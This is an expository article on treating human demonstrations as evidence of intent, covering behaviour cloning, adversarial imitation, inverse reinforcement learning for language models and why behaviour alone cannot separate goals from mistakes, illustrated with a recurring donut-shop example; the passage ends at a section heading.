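# Treating human demonstrations as evidence of intent

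## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone else performing it. These examples, called demonstrations, might be a log of a driver's steering or an answer that a person wrote to a question. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) use the word only for records that contain both the situations a demonstrator met and the actions the demonstrator took in them. They note that the field is also called learning from demonstration and apprenticeship learning. The demonstrator can be a machine, as when a slow planning algorithm supplies examples for a fast neural network. People are the harder case because they make mistakes and some of what they do is not what they want to do.

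People usually turn to demonstrations because the goal is hard to write down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988. Its designer had it mimic human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a score. Helpfulness in a chatbot is also hard to express this way. But a recorded demonstration contains only the behaviour, not the goal behind it. If a car turns right at a crossroads, the log contains only the entry "right". It doesn't show where the driver was going, how close the driver came to going left, or whether the driver meant to take the next turning and misjudged the distance.

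### From examples to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A reward function scores outcomes by how well they serve a goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high total reward. Demonstrations don't come with a reward function, so a learner can either learn a policy from them directly or try to infer a reward function first.

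Behaviour cloning goes straight to the policy. It treats each recorded situation s as a question and the demonstrator's action a as the correct answer, and it adjusts the policy π to make the recorded answers as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs.

Supervised fine-tuning, a common step in turning a raw language model into an assistant, is the same procedure applied to text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of each token the human writer chose.

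Cloning has a well-known weakness unrelated to intent. A small error takes the learner into a situation the demonstrator never met, where further errors are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard bounds. If the clone errs at a rate ε in the demonstrator's own situations, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε. If the demonstrator also supplies correct actions for the situations the learner gets into, the growth falls to Tε. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, these bounds are 100 and 1, ignoring a constant. The added corrections are useful, but they only make the learner a closer copy of whatever the demonstrator supplies.

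Adversarial imitation addresses the same weakness in a different way. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the best-known version, which trains two networks against each other. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the loop, the learner first acts with its current policy. A classifier then trains on labelled runs from the learner and the demonstrator until it can tell them apart. Next, the learner updates its policy by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for behaviour that the classifier classifies as the demonstrator's. The cycle repeats until the classifier does little better than chance. Because the comparison covers all the situations the learner reaches, drifting off course lowers its reward. That reward measures only how closely the learner resembles the demonstrator.

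Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the change as one from "how" the demonstrator solves a task to "why". The practical attraction is that a reward function can transfer to new settings. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue that it is generally the most compact and portable description of a task, since a learner that has it can compute a new policy when the surroundings change. For example, if a street on someone's route closes, you can plan a new route if you know their destination, but not if you only have a list of their turns.

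### Target or evidence

Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation both train the learner to reproduce the demonstration. For language models, Sun and van der Schaar show that the two methods minimise different measures of distance between the learner's distribution of answers and the demonstrator's. Cloning tends to spread probability over everything the demonstrator did, while the adversarial method, in the form they analyse, tends to concentrate it on the most common behaviour. But both distances reach zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a perfect learner of either kind would make the same mistakes as the demonstrator, equally often.

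Copying the demonstrator is often fine. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitation learning is not in general meant to outperform the expert. If the demonstrator is good at the task and the learner will face similar situations, a copy is what one wants, and there is no need to work out what the demonstrator had in mind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly concede that when IRL serves only as a tool for imitation, the inferred reward need not match the demonstrator's real intentions, so long as it helps the learner imitate. It does have to match when the purpose is to find out what somebody wants.

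For that purpose the demonstration is better treated as evidence. Ramachandran and Amir did this explicitly: they started from a prior, a spread of belief over possible reward functions, and used the expert's actions to update it. The rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(intent | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | intent) × P(intent).

The left side is how plausible a goal is after one has watched the behaviour, and the last term is how plausible it was before. The middle term is the probability that a person with that goal would have behaved that way. It requires an account of how people get from goals to actions, including their mistakes. This account is the demonstrator model, which Skalse and Abate call the "behavioural model". The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the product for each candidate goal and rescales the results to add up to one.

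The inferred goal depends heavily on the middle term, the probability that the demonstrator model gives to the behavior under each goal. Jacob Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the pitfalls of IRL, describe someone who walks from home to a café that has already closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person wants either a drink at the café or a stroll, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that people who want a stroll take this route one time in five. If the model assumes that people know the opening hours, someone who wants a drink would hardly ever make the trip, say with probability 0.01. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.009 for the drink and 0.02 for the stroll, so the probability of the stroll is about 69%. Now suppose the model allows for people who don't know the hours, so that someone who wants a drink makes the trip half the time. For the same walk and the same priors,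 the products become 0.45 and 0.02, and the probability of the drink rises from about 31% to about 96%.

Ramachandran and Amir filled in the middle term by assuming that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that the expert's policy does not change over time. The second assumption makes the probability of a whole record the product of the probabilities of its separate actions. In their model, better actions are more likely than worse ones but not certain, so the expert can make mistakes. They also proved that Ng and Russell's older algorithm, which has no explicit prior, can behave as if it had one. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, the older algorithm gives the same answer as Ramachandran and Amir's would if theirs reported only the most probable reward under a particular prior, in which most situations are likely to carry little reward.

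Inferring a reward function is not enough to escape copying, and can lead to the same policy that cloning aims for. Ho and Ermon proved this for a standard form of IRL with no restriction or penalty on the rewards it may choose. If the demonstrator tries every action in every situation at least occasionally, a policy trained on the inferred reward by the matching form of reinforcement learning meets the same situations and takes the same actions exactly as often as the demonstrator did.

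To do better than the demonstrator, a learner has to discard some of the observed behaviour, and it needs grounds for choosing which part. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this point about using IRL to build systems that outperform human experts. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person would only imitate that person. Any improvement comes from the part of the model that treats some of the person's behaviour as error, which is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would for designing a city or running a company.

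### Where behaviour and intent come apart

Even a demonstration without mistakes can leave intent unclear, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. A student who spends every evening with a textbook may love the subject, or may dislike it and want to pass an exam in June, and the evenings look the same until then. Steinhardt and Evans give a similar example, in which someone does a boring task for 99 days for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. That set always includes a reward function that gives every outcome the same score, since no behaviour can then be worse than any other. Skalse and Abate expect this kind of ambiguity to be irreducible, because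 people can do the same thing for different reasons.

Random error is scatter around the intended action. A baker who wants five grams of salt in each loaf and measures by spoon might put in four grams one day and six the next. If the scatter is about a gram and is not biased in either direction, the average over 100 loaves will typically be within about a tenth of a gram of what the baker intended. Choices between options do not average in the same way, but a person who occasionally presses the wrong button in the lift still presses the right one on most days, so the most common choice reveals the intention. Most demonstrator models in IRL assume this kind of error, including the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value.

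If the baker's scale reads a gram low, every loaf gets six grams instead of five, and the average is still six after a thousand loaves. This is systematic error. It recurs in the same direction, so more data of the same kind only makes an observer surer of the wrong figure. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that this person wants to smoke, and will still predict their smoking very well. Evans and colleagues trace such errors to lasting false beliefs, poor planning and biases such as time inconsistency, where people make plans that they later abandon. Forgetting also causes systematic error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine an algorithm that watches someone repeatedly forget their passwords and infers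 that the person intends to keep resetting them.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic can depend on whose behaviour is pooled. One baker's faulty scale skews every loaf in the same direction. Across a hundred bakers with different scales, the errors may cancel out, but they will not cancel if all the bakers bought the same model of scale.

In real data these gaps occur together, and the record doesn't show which is which. Sun and van der Schaar describe human behaviour as often noisy, partial or biased, but still regard it as among the most informative sources for training language models. More recordings of the same kind reduce the effect of noise, but they do much less to distinguish between rival goals. More recordings alone also cannot separate a goal from a systematic error, and Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems for this limit.

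### Ten evenings

In a simple example, a person who walks home past a donut shop and a vegetarian café eats at the donut shop on seven evenings out of ten and at the café on the other three. The setting comes from Evans and colleagues, whose simulated walkers choose among donut stores, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop, but the counts are made up.

Suppose a person goes to a donut shop most evenings and to a café on the others. The person may like donuts and occasionally go elsewhere, in which case the donut evenings show what the person wants and the café evenings are exceptions. Or the person may prefer the café, set out for it most evenings, and give in to temptation on passing the donut shop. In that case the café evenings show what the person wants, even though there are fewer of them.

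For behaviour cloning the choice between these explanations makes no difference. Let p be the probability that the cloned policy assigns to donuts. Training looks for the p that makes the record most probable, which means maximising

7 log p + 3 log(1 − p),

and the maximum is at p = 0.7. The clone eats donuts on 70% of evenings. Adversarial imitation would settle at the same figure if it matched the record perfectly, since at any other figure a good enough classifier could tell the clone's evenings from the person's.

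If the clone's job is to order this person's dinner, the best order depends on why the person’s choices varied. If the person likes donuts and the café evenings were slips, the clone should order donuts every night. If the person prefers the café but keeps giving in, it should order from the café every night, and its actual orders are wrong on seven evenings out of ten. The 70/30 mixture is right only if the person made no mistakes and wants variety in roughly that ratio. This third explanation is plausible. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of a simulated walker's behaviour, a wish for variety was one of the options.

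Watching for longer would not obviously help. If the next hundred evenings also divide about 70 to 30, all three accounts will have predicted them equally well, so a test of predictive accuracy cannot rank them. Evans and colleagues gave their program the route the walker took, which can show that someone was heading for the café before turning in at the donut store. A list of dinners cannot show this. From three such walks, two of which ended in donuts, their program inferred that the walker more likely preferred the café, whereas a model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The record of the ten evenings shows only where the person ate, not the route.

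## Copying answers versus learning what makes an answer good

Copying can go wrong even when every demonstration is correct, because most questions have several good answers and a demonstration shows only one. A maths problem can have millions of valid written solutions, counting differences in method, wording and punctuation. A student gets full marks for any of them, even if the wording differs from the teacher's.

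Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, turn this into a precise problem. A question x arrives, the learner gives one answer y, and an unknown reward function r*(x, y) scores that answer between 0 and 1. In the simplest case a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a policy's average score is its accuracy. The learner never sees a score. It sees m questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, and it has to come within ε of the demonstrator's average score on new questions:

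learner's score ≥ demonstrator's score − ε.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model fits this description if one treats the whole answer as a single action.

### Simple demonstrators or simple rewards

To generalise from examples, a learner has to assume something about where they came from. The demonstrator-class assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set Π, while the reward can be anything. The reward-class assumption is that the true reward function belongs to a known set R, while the demonstrator can behave in any way. Either assumption helps only if the set is small, as measured by the logarithm of its number of members. For a neural network, this logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, since a network with N parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2^(32N) possible settings, and the base-2 logarithm of that is 32N.

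For written maths solutions, the demonstrator-class assumption requires a model of how particular students write, including their favourite methods and phrasing, while the reward-class assumption requires only a marking scheme. Joshi and colleagues prove that, when the demonstrator is always right, assuming a small reward class is weaker than assuming a small demonstrator class. Any set of demonstrators yields a set of rewards that is no larger, because each demonstrator defines a reward that scores 1 for every answer that demonstrator might give and 0 for every other answer.

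The reverse conversion can turn one marking scheme into an enormous number of possible demonstrators. Suppose there are 100 questions with ten correct answers each, and consider only demonstrators who choose evenly among some subset of the correct answers to each question. A single marking scheme then allows 1,023 subsets for each question and 1,023^100 demonstrators overall, a number with 301 digits. Its logarithm grows in proportion to the number of questions, so a guarantee based on it requires more examples as the set of possible questions gets larger.

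### What cloning guarantees

Cloning is what statisticians call maximum likelihood, here with the policy chosen from Π. It works very well when Π is small and contains the demonstrator. Drawing on earlier work by Foster and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues show that if the demonstrator is always optimal then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone falls short of the demonstrator's score by at most

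6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m.

For an imperfect demonstrator, the general bound is the square root of this quantity. With a million candidate demonstrators and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 105. Getting within 1% takes about 10,500 examples from a perfect demonstrator, or about 1.05 million under the general bound. Training the clone does not require knowing the reward, because two policies that give the same answers equally often earn the same score.

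This guarantee applies to the exact best fit. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out that training a neural network does not find the exact best fit. They know of no study of how the resulting error affects performance.

### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Suppose we no longer assume a class of demonstrators, only a small set of candidate rewards. The natural way to clone the demonstrator is to search over every policy that would always be right under some reward in the set. Joshi and colleagues give a very small example in which this fails. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. One candidate reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. The true reward is the one that accepts only 0, so a correct demonstrator always answers 0.

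After any number of such demonstrations, both rewards still fit the data. A maximum-likelihood policy repeats the demonstrated 0 on training questions, but it can answer 1 on a new question, because the lenient reward allows this and the likelihood depends only on the training questions. If there are so many possible questions that almost every test question is new, the policy can be wrong almost all the time. No sample size rules this out, since the pool of questions can always be large enough for the same failure to occur.

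In practice, a neural network that had seen only zeros would almost certainly answer 0. The theorem shows that some maximum-likelihood policy fails, but others with equal likelihood succeed. The network would succeed because of its tendency to extend patterns, which is not part of the likelihood objective.

Maximum likelihood can still fail if each reward is assigned a single policy, which chooses evenly among the answers that the reward accepts. This set of policies is as small as R, but the best fit can be unique and still wrong. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts 11 of them and a rival accepts 10, and the two share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The rival's policy gives this answer with probability 1/10, and the true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the rival's policy, which is right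 one time in ten, and more demonstrations only strengthen that choice. The error comes from modelling the demonstrator as choosing evenly among accepted answers, when the demonstrator always gives the same one.

### Keeping weights on the candidate rewards

The method that Joshi and colleagues propose doesn't model the demonstrator's habits. It keeps a weight for each candidate reward and chooses answers by weighted vote. For a demonstrator who is always correct, it works as follows:

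1. Give every reward in R a weight of 1.
2. When a question arrives, add up for each possible answer the weights of the rewards that accept it. Output the answer with the largest total.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer. Set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own output. Leave the other weights alone and go on to the next question.

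In the example with answers 0 and 1, both rewards start with a weight of 1. Answer 0 has a total of 2, because both rewards accept it, and answer 1 has a total of 1. The learner outputs 0, which is correct and would also be correct if the lenient reward were the true one. The demonstration is also 0, so no weight changes, and the learner keeps answering 0 to every new question. Even after a million demonstrations, the two rewards have equal weight, so the learner has not identified which one is true.

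The doubling step is less obvious, since the learner is never told whether its own output was wrong. It matters when most of the candidates are wrong in the same way. Suppose there are 100 candidate rewards, and each question has a popular wrong answer that only the true reward rejects. The demonstrated answer is correct, but a different two of the false rewards reject it on each question. A learner using a plain majority vote picks the popular wrong answer, then drops those two false rewards, and can make this mistake 49 times in a row. With doubling, the true reward's weight rises to 2 after the first mistake. The two answers then tie at 97 on the second question, so the learner may be wrong once more, which raises the true reward's weight to 4. From then on the demonstrated answer has the larger total and the learner is always right.

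The proof that mistakes are rare takes two steps. The total weight never rises. The learner's output had the largest total, so the rewards that accept only the output weigh at least as much together as the rewards that accept only the demonstrated answer. Step 3 removes all the weight of the former, and step 4 adds an amount equal to the weight of the latter. The total therefore stays at or below its starting value of |R|. Meanwhile the true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it weighs 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. Hence

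M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidate rewards, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, no matter how many questions follow or how many correct answers each one has. To get a fixed policy from this procedure, the learner runs through the training examples once and saves the voting rule in force at each one. It then answers each new question with a saved rule picked at random. If the demonstrator is perfect, this requires on the order of log|R|/ε examples, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards and ε is the target error rate.

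This method differs from both cloning and inverse reinforcement learning. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner who knows this needs no examples to get full marks, but with endlessly many questions, no amount of data would let it reproduce a particular demonstrator's choices. The method uses its weighted combination of rewards only to choose an answer that holds up under the remaining candidates, not to settle on a reward that explains the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire had already used this idea in 2007, in an algorithm with a slower guarantee. The drawback is computational, because a direct implementation stores one weight per candidate, so for a reward network its memory grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues offer no practical version for language models and leave open which reward class to use.

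### When the demonstrator is sometimes wrong

In the procedure above, a single wrong demonstration permanently reduces the true reward's weight to zero, because the true reward scores that demonstration as wrong. Joshi and colleagues therefore soften the update for imperfect demonstrators, using a number γ between 0 and 1. When answers are either right or wrong, the update multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + γ if that reward scores the learner's output as wrong, and by 1 − γ if it scores the demonstration as wrong. With γ = 0.5, one bad demonstration halves the true reward's weight, which can later increase again.

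A small γ limits the damage from bad demonstrations but makes the learner slower to act on good ones. The bound on the learner's mistakes shows the trade-off:

learner's mistakes ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's mistakes + log₂|R| / γ.

With 1,024 candidate rewards and a demonstrator who gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the best γ is about 0.22 and the bound is about 189 mistakes, or 89 more than the demonstrator made. With 4,000 questions and the same error rate, the excess is about 179 mistakes, which is 4.5% of the questions instead of 8.9%. Halving the excess rate therefore takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much when the demonstrator is perfect. In general, the number of examples needed to bring the excess rate down to ε is of order 1/ε with a perfect demonstrator and 1/ε² with an imperfect one. For an excess rate of 1%, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 examples,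 before multiplying by the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this limitation in general. Its example has one question and two possible answers, *a* and *b*. Either only *a* is correct and the demonstrator answers *a* with probability 1/2 + 2ε, or only *b* is correct and the demonstrator answers *b* with that probability. A learner that guesses at random scores 1/2, which is 2ε below the demonstrator. To do well enough, it has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours.

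With ε = 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time. We would expect 52 correct answers in 100 demonstrations, but chance typically moves the count by about five, which hides the small lead over an even split. In 10,000 demonstrations we would expect 5,200 correct answers, and chance typically moves the count by only about 50, so the lead of 200 is clear. Detecting a bias of size ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations.

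If the learner may return two answers and the better one counts, it can return both a and b. It then scores 1 without having estimated anything. Chakraborty and Ma show that this works beyond the toy case. For any demonstrator, a learner that returns k ≥ 2 answers needs a number of examples of order

(1/ε) × (log|R| / log k + log(1/δ)).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate reward. It first picks the answer that satisfies the rewards with the largest total weight, then repeatedly adds the answer that satisfies the most remaining weight, up to k answers. With right-or-wrong rewards, a reward's weight is multiplied by 1 + k/4 if the demonstration satisfied it and none of the learner's answers did, and by 3/4 in the opposite case. Going from one answer to two removes the 1/ε² dependence, and further answers reduce the dependence on the number of candidate rewards. With a million candidate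 rewards, the ratio log|R|/log k is about 20 for two answers and 6 for ten. The second improvement can disappear if a single policy has to do well under every candidate reward at once, as in methods that train against several possible goals, but the first remains.

Returning several answers leaves someone else to choose between them. This is reasonable for a program that one can test or a proof that software can check. It is less useful for medical advice, because two contradictory answers don't help a patient much. Chakraborty and Ma assume that the best of the k answers counts, and they leave open what happens when the checker is imperfect.

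### The demonstrator's score is the benchmark

All these results compare the learner's score with the demonstrator's. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on replies from its support staff, who are right on 95% of questions and always quote an outdated refund period on the other 5%. A chatbot that is also right on 95% of questions meets the guarantee, even if it gives the outdated refund period whenever the staff would. Matching the demonstrators' score is therefore no evidence that the learner corrected a flaw they share. Weak-to-strong training, in which a model learns from a less accurate supervisor, aims to beat the supervisor, so it needs more than a guarantee of matching the supervisor's score.

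In the example of the ten dinners, the guarantee even rules out a substantial improvement. Suppose R contains two rewards, one that is 1 only for donuts and one that is 1 only for the café, and the person chooses donuts 70% of the time. A learner that orders donuts with probability p scores p under the donut reward and 1 − p under the café reward, so any gain under one is an equal loss under the other. The demonstrator scores 0.7 and 0.3. To come within ε of the demonstrator whichever reward is true, the learner has to keep p between 0.7 − ε and 0.7 + ε. It ends up with the clone's mixture, although its method was not cloning.

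Breaking this tie requires a further assumption. We could drop the donut reward from R because we know something about the person's goals, or we could assume a limit on how often the person gets it wrong. If the person is wrong on at most 40% of evenings, the café cannot be what they want, since they would then be wrong on 70%. The learner can then order donuts every night. The guaranteed score is still only 0.7 − ε, and the assumed limit could be false. If the person wanted the café and kept giving in to temptation, the learner would now be wrong every night instead of on 70% of nights.

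### Rewards from written answers

Language models make it easy to compare demonstrations with a learner's own attempts. In their survey, Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision problem in which everything except the reward is known. A model can produce any number of attempts, but there is no given reward to score them with. The methods below train a network to score them, or extract scores from a network already trained on the demonstrations. None of these methods keeps a weight for every possible reward.

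An obvious source of scores is the kind of classifier used in adversarial imitation, which learns to tell demonstrated answers from the model's own. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) explain in *InverseRLignment* that such a classifier can reward format or choice of verbs, whether or not the answer is good. The demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, whose style differs from the learner's in many small ways, and the classifier can use those differences to tell the two apart.

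Their remedy is to leave the demonstrations out of the comparison. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from those the model gave before fine-tuning. Because both sets of answers now come from closely related models, more of the difference between them should come from what the demonstrations taught.

The experiments tested this on prompts about harmlessness and helpfulness, with GPT-4 as the demonstrator and two small models, GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, as learners. At test time, the fine-tuned model wrote several answers and the learned reward picked one. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the picked answer to an ordinary answer from the fine-tuned model in 68% of harmlessness cases and 93% of helpfulness cases. The learned reward was also competitive with one trained on human preference comparisons,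 winning 42% to 23% on harmlessness and losing 32% to 38% on helpfulness, with the rest ties.

We can learn little about GPT-4's own flaws from these results, because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the answers. The study also scored answers with publicly available reward models, which are a more independent check, but it did not plant a known flaw in the demonstrations and look for it in the reward. There is reason to expect that the reward would favor such a flaw. If the demonstrator adds needless disclaimers, fine-tuning makes the model add more of them, and the classifier learns that disclaimers mark the better set of answers. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers could then produce more disclaimers than the demonstrator used.

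### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Supervised fine-tuning turns out to contain a reward already. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that it is equivalent to a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, a form of IRL that learns a policy and a reward through a single function. Let Q(s, a) be the model's raw score for token a after text s, and let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens. The model's probability for a token then satisfies

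log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The IRL objective adds up Q(s, a) − V(s′) along each demonstrated text, where s′ is the text after adding the token, and subtracts V at the start. Each V(s′) is the V(s) of the next step, so regrouping the terms leaves only the sum of log π(a | s), which is the fine-tuning objective. The result holds when later tokens count as much as earlier ones and the IRL method places no extra penalty on the reward.

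The equivalence adds no information about the demonstrator. It relies on the Boltzmann model, which assigns higher reward to whatever the demonstrator does more often. For the dinners, the implied reward for donuts exceeds the reward for the café by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximised this reward would choose donuts every night. This would eliminate the demonstrator's mistakes if the café evenings were slips, but would repeat the mistake every night if the donut evenings were the slips.

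Li and colleagues reward each token by its log-probability minus its log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. They subtract the second term because log-probabilities are never positive, so a policy that maximises their sum learns to write short answers. In one example, the model calculates five hours of overtime pay at 1.2 times a rate of $10. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2, the altered digit received a low reward and most of the other tokens kept their rewards.

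They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public collection that includes answers written by language models, and then trained them further with this reward. GPT-4o preferred the results to those of the plain fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons across three benchmarks. Without the halfway checkpoint, the figure fell to between 40% and 51%, so the gain depends on the subtraction. The method also beat SPIN by about 2 to 10 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN as a self-play method that repeatedly trains the model to favour the demonstrated answer over its own previous one. This would train the model towards the wrong answer whenever its own was right and the demonstrator's was wrong.

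Using the halfway checkpoint changes which flaws are rewarded. If the model had fully picked up a bad habit by the halfway point, the two log-probabilities are about equal and the reward is near zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the habit. A habit that became more likely in the second half gets a positive reward, just as a useful skill would. The subtraction separates what the model learned early from what it learned late, and that distinction has no particular connection to what the demonstrator intended.

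### Rewards for reasoning

Two step-by-step solutions can reach the same final answer by different routes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses this in an adversarial method called R-AIRL, which trains a classifier, the critic. The positive examples are the demonstrated solutions and any of the model's solutions that end in the demonstrated answer. The negative examples are the model's solutions that end in a different answer, and copies of the demonstrations with deliberate errors. As in other adversarial imitation methods, the critic's output is the reward.

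The model's own solutions appear among both the positive and the negative examples, so the critic can't succeed by recognising who wrote a solution. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions, labelling every demonstration positive and every model solution negative gave an accuracy of 31%. Labelling solutions by their final answer instead raised accuracy to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the deliberate errors raised the correlation to 0.54.

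The main experiments compared R-AIRL with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning from a verifier that has access to the correct answers. In the version shown here, the critic gives one score per solution. The figures are the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
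| GSM8K (school maths) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason (medicine) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

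On school maths, the gains over fine-tuning are around 14 to 16 points and come close to what the verifier achieves. Elsewhere the gains are small, with overlapping confidence intervals, and Llama does worse than with fine-tuning. Scoring every token was less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4% on GSM8K with that version.

The reward also helped choose among 16 sampled solutions, beating a random pick in 26 of 27 settings. It could often locate errors too. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted a wrong number or operator into a correct solution, the sharpest drop in reward fell within seven tokens of the error in up to 86% of cases, 30 points above chance. But these errors closely resemble those the critic trained on, so the result is weaker evidence that it would detect new kinds of mistakes.

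Mistakes in the demonstrations would give the critic wrong training labels. If a demonstrated answer is wrong, a solution by the model that reaches the same wrong answer counts as a positive example, and a correct solution counts as a negative one. Occasional mistakes of this sort might have little effect, since most of the other examples still favour sound reasoning. But if the demonstrators always round a dose in the wrong direction, the critic would probably learn to reward that error. The deliberate errors don't prevent this, because they mark departures from the demonstration as bad and leave the demonstration itself in the positive set. The main comparisons do not test whether the method can correct such a flaw, which would require demonstrations with a known, repeated mistake and a separate answer key to score the results.

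## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

If demonstrators always round a dose in the wrong direction, a learner needs some way to tell that the rounding is a mistake and not part of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal this, even in unlimited amounts. Their argument has four premises:

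1. A person has a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses.
2. An observer can learn at most the person's policy.
3. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that policy.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right combination of planner and reward.

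If all four hold, finding out what somebody wants takes assumptions that no amount of watching can supply.

A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π = p(R). Inferring R from π is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name the first. The first could be any number if the second is unrestricted. The third premise holds because, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. A planner is the same thing as a demonstrator model. Most IRL methods fix this model in advance, but in this setting, as Skalse and Abate describe it, the learner has to infer both the model and the reward from a single stream of data.

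Armstrong and Mindermann's second premise favours the observer by assuming perfect knowledge of the policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. Christiano calls a similar test the "easy goal inference problem". The learner gets unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to produce a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version far from solved.

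### Five explanations of the same dinners

The person in the example ate donuts on seven evenings and went to the café on three. Suppose their route home passed the donut shop only on the seven donut evenings, and that this rule never fails, so an observer who knows the route can predict every dinner.

Two ordinary explanations still fit: the person may not like donuts enough to make a detour, or may prefer the café but give in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann add three explanations that fit equally well, which they call degenerate. An indifferent planner follows the rule about routes whatever the reward is, so the reward can be zero for everything. A greedy planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what the person does. An anti-rational planner always picks the action with the lowest reward, and the person's choices have the lowest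 reward.

The table shows which dinner a helper should have delivered to this person's home under each explanation.

| Explanation | Reward | Seven evenings past the donut shop | Three evenings on the other street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers donuts, avoids detours | Higher for donuts | Donuts | Donuts |
| Prefers the café, gives in to temptation | Higher for the café | Café | Café |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for every dinner | Either | Either |
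| Greedy planner | 1 for the dinner the person chose, 0 for the other | Donuts | Café |
| Anti-rational planner | −1 for the dinner the person chose, 0 for the other | Café | Donuts |

All five explanations predict the same dinners perfectly, but together they support every possible combination of orders. The anti-rational trick also works on the ordinary explanations. Reversing any reward and pairing it with a planner that reverses it back before acting leaves the behaviour unchanged.

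### Three kinds of ambiguity

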